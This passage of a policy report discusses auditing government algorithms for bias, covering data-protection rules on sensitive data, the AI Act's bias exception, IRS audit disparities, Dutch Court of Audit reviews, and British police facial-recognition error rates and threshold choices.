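- **Consent.** People can explicitly agree to the use of their data. But welfare applicants may fear that a refusal will count against them, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.
- **Statistics and research.** National law can permit sensitive data for these purposes, with safeguards. Statistics Netherlands could therefore give the auditors of the student-grant checks totals for groups without revealing anyone's background.
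- **Bias correction under the AI Act.** The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the developer of a high-risk AI system use sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. The developer must restrict access, document why it needs the data and delete it afterwards.

The statistical approach is probably the best of these for a public body, because the agency never learns anyone's ethnicity. It works well in the Netherlands, where the statistics office knows where people's parents were born. It would be harder in France, where the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race, although they may use facts such as country of birth.

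The AI Act's exception does not let the developer pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so an outside auditor would have to write the tests and let the developer run them. Amsterdam and the journalists who examined Smart Check worked this way for separate legal reasons. Lighthouse Reports found the arrangement time-consuming but thinks it could become a template for auditing public systems. The exception is also limited to AI. The student-grant formula used no machine learning, so it would probably have fallen outside the Act despite the harm it did. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use a system someone else developed, and to AI that is not high-risk.

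British law is more permissive. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnic origin to monitor whether they treat people equally. In the United States, the main obstacle is often that an agency never collected the data. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

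The researchers traced much of the gap to what the selection process looked for. Choosing returns likely to contain some error, particularly in claims for tax credits, leads to more audits of Black taxpayers than choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax. The US health-care score went wrong in a similar way because its developers chose the wrong quantity to predict. For high-impact systems, the OMB memo now requires a written assessment of whether the predicted quantity suits the purpose. Such an assessment could have helped identify this problem without any data on race.

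### What the Netherlands Court of Audit found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, began examining algorithms earlier than most of its counterparts. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) checked nine systems against basic requirements for management and accountability, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three met all the requirements. The six that fell short included the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when certain crimes are most likely. The police had not checked it for bias.

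The auditors mostly examined each organisation's controls over its system and did not recount the errors for each group of people. A system could therefore meet every requirement and still be biased in a way nobody had checked. But this kind of audit is quick enough to cover many systems, and it shows which organisations have never tested theirs. The student-grant agency would have done badly on such an audit years before the press investigation, because it had no record of how it chose the students on whom it based its formula.

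In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed AI in central government, and 70 organisations reported 433 systems, some of them still experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5%, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. Some of the unassessed systems, such as programs that transcribe meetings, were probably harmless, but nobody can know that about a particular system without at least briefly considering what could go wrong.

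This count also relied on what organisations chose to report, but it gave parliament and the public a figure to compare with the register. New Yorkers have no such figure for their city's annual list. Organisations are more likely to register systems they are proud of. Amsterdam, for example, published a detailed entry for Smart Check. A researcher who studied only the register would therefore get too favourable a picture of Dutch practice.

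### The face-matching threshold in Britain

British police had an inventory entry, a legal duty and a competent test, and still used a facial recognition system they knew was biased. The system searches the Police National Database, which contains more than 19 million custody photos, including photos of people who were never convicted. An officer submits a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera. The software gives each custody photo a similarity score and returns those above a threshold as possible matches, which trained staff compare with the picture by eye.

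A search like this can go wrong even with very accurate software, because it makes many comparisons. If the chance of wrongly matching any one photo were one in a billion, about 2% of searches through 19 million photos would still return the wrong person. A small difference in accuracy between groups can therefore produce a large difference in wrong matches.

The duty to check for such differences dates from at least 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled on live facial recognition in *Bridges v South Wales Police*. The manufacturer had refused to give details of the software's training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that the police still had their own duty under equality law, and should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

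The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test for the national database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, evaluated software from Cognitec that police were already using. The laboratory did not need the company's secrets because it could run searches and count the errors. The Home Office published a summary on 4 December 2025.

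The main measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. The AI Incident Database reproduces a news report with the results at a low threshold. The last column shows how many of 10,000 such searches in each group would return a false match.

| Group | False positive identification rate | Searches with a wrong match |
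|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

At this setting, a search for a Black person who was not in the database was about 140 times as likely to return a wrong match as a search for a white person. An audit by race alone would have missed that the problem mostly affected Black women.

Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police leaders learned of it in September 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that the system now produced too few leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Police leaders reversed the change the following month.

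The higher threshold would have caused the forces an operational problem. Out of 1,000 searches, 140 would have returned at least one possible match, instead of 560. At the lower threshold, some of the other 420 would have led to the right person, possibly in cases of rape or murder with no other evidence. But some would have returned only innocent people, and the forces' figures do not separate the two. The number of leads is a proxy for the number of crimes solved, and it rises with wrong matches as well as right ones. To justify the lower threshold, the police would have needed to follow up a sample of searches and count how many correct identifications they would have lost at the higher one.

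The main defence of the lower threshold is that a person checks every match, which does prevent many errors. But if checkers rejected 95% of wrong matches in every group, about 28 of the 550 wrong matches for Black people would remain, compared with 0.2 of the 4 for white people. The ratio between the groups would not change. It could even grow, because psychologists have long found that people are worse at telling apart unfamiliar faces from ethnic groups other than their own.

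Soon after publication, the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm that had shown "no statistically significant" bias in tests, and it asked the police inspectorate to review forces' use of facial recognition. The data protection regulator asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", according to Quinn. The government also opened a consultation on the police's use of facial recognition and biometrics. In a joint statement, APCC (2025), the association of the elected officials who oversee police forces, said that nobody had found harm in an individual case but attributed this more to luck than design. Its members objected that people who knew about the fault had not told the communities it affected.

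The new algorithm may remove most of the conflict between fairness and usefulness, since better software can find more of the right people at a threshold that returns few wrong ones. However, a finding of "no statistically significant" bias is reassuring only if the test included enough people from each group. The result also holds only at particular thresholds. If forces again find they are getting too few leads, they will have the same reason to lower the threshold.

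### What money can fix, and what needs law

More money would help with incomplete inventories and missing documents, because agencies need staff to compare the lists, record the checks and read the results. The IRS has been losing people who could do this work. It costs little compared with what governments spend on technology. New York spent well over a hundred times as much on MyCity as Amsterdam spent on Smart Check and its bias tests. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding their positions, because AI companies offer higher salaries than public pay scales allow.

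A public body can deal with supplier secrecy without a large budget or a new law if it does so before signing a contract. It can refuse to buy software unless the supplier allows independent tests and the publication of their results. It has much less power over the supplier once it depends on the software. New York could similarly require disclosure of AI tools before approving a facade inspection.

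Legislators have to decide who may use data on ethnic origin to test for bias and under what safeguards, because funding alone cannot provide that permission. The law should cover simple formulas as well as AI. Legislators could also require agencies to have their systems tested through the national statistics office. Under that requirement, Rotterdam's careless failure to check its system for bias would also have been illegal.

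The hardest obstacle is that public auditors can usually only recommend changes. Agencies usually agree with the recommendations, as the IRS and the Department of Agriculture did, but after three years New York City had only partly carried out its own. Harmful systems have mostly been stopped by ministers, city officials and judges. In February 2020, for example, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud, because the law behind it did not protect people's privacy well enough. Campaigners had filed the case almost two years earlier.

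To solve this, the OMB memo directs agencies to stop using systems that break the rules, but each agency judges its own compliance and grants its own waivers. A law could instead make permission to run a high-impact system expire on a fixed date unless the agency has filed its assessment with an outside body. Agencies already have a mechanism for this in the authorisation to operate, which the Department of Agriculture requires for every IT system. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends a risk assessment and an authorisation decision before any AI tool is allowed on the network.

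An automatic stop would sometimes itself cause harm. If the IRS filed its papers late, it might have to switch off a program that protects taxpayers from identity theft. The outside body would therefore need to be able to grant short extensions and publish its reasons.

The British police had good evidence of bias and decided privately that the leads were worth the risk, which fell mainly on other people. A deadline for paperwork would not have changed that outcome. Parliament could have a regulator outside the police choose the threshold and require it to publish that threshold with the error rates for each group.
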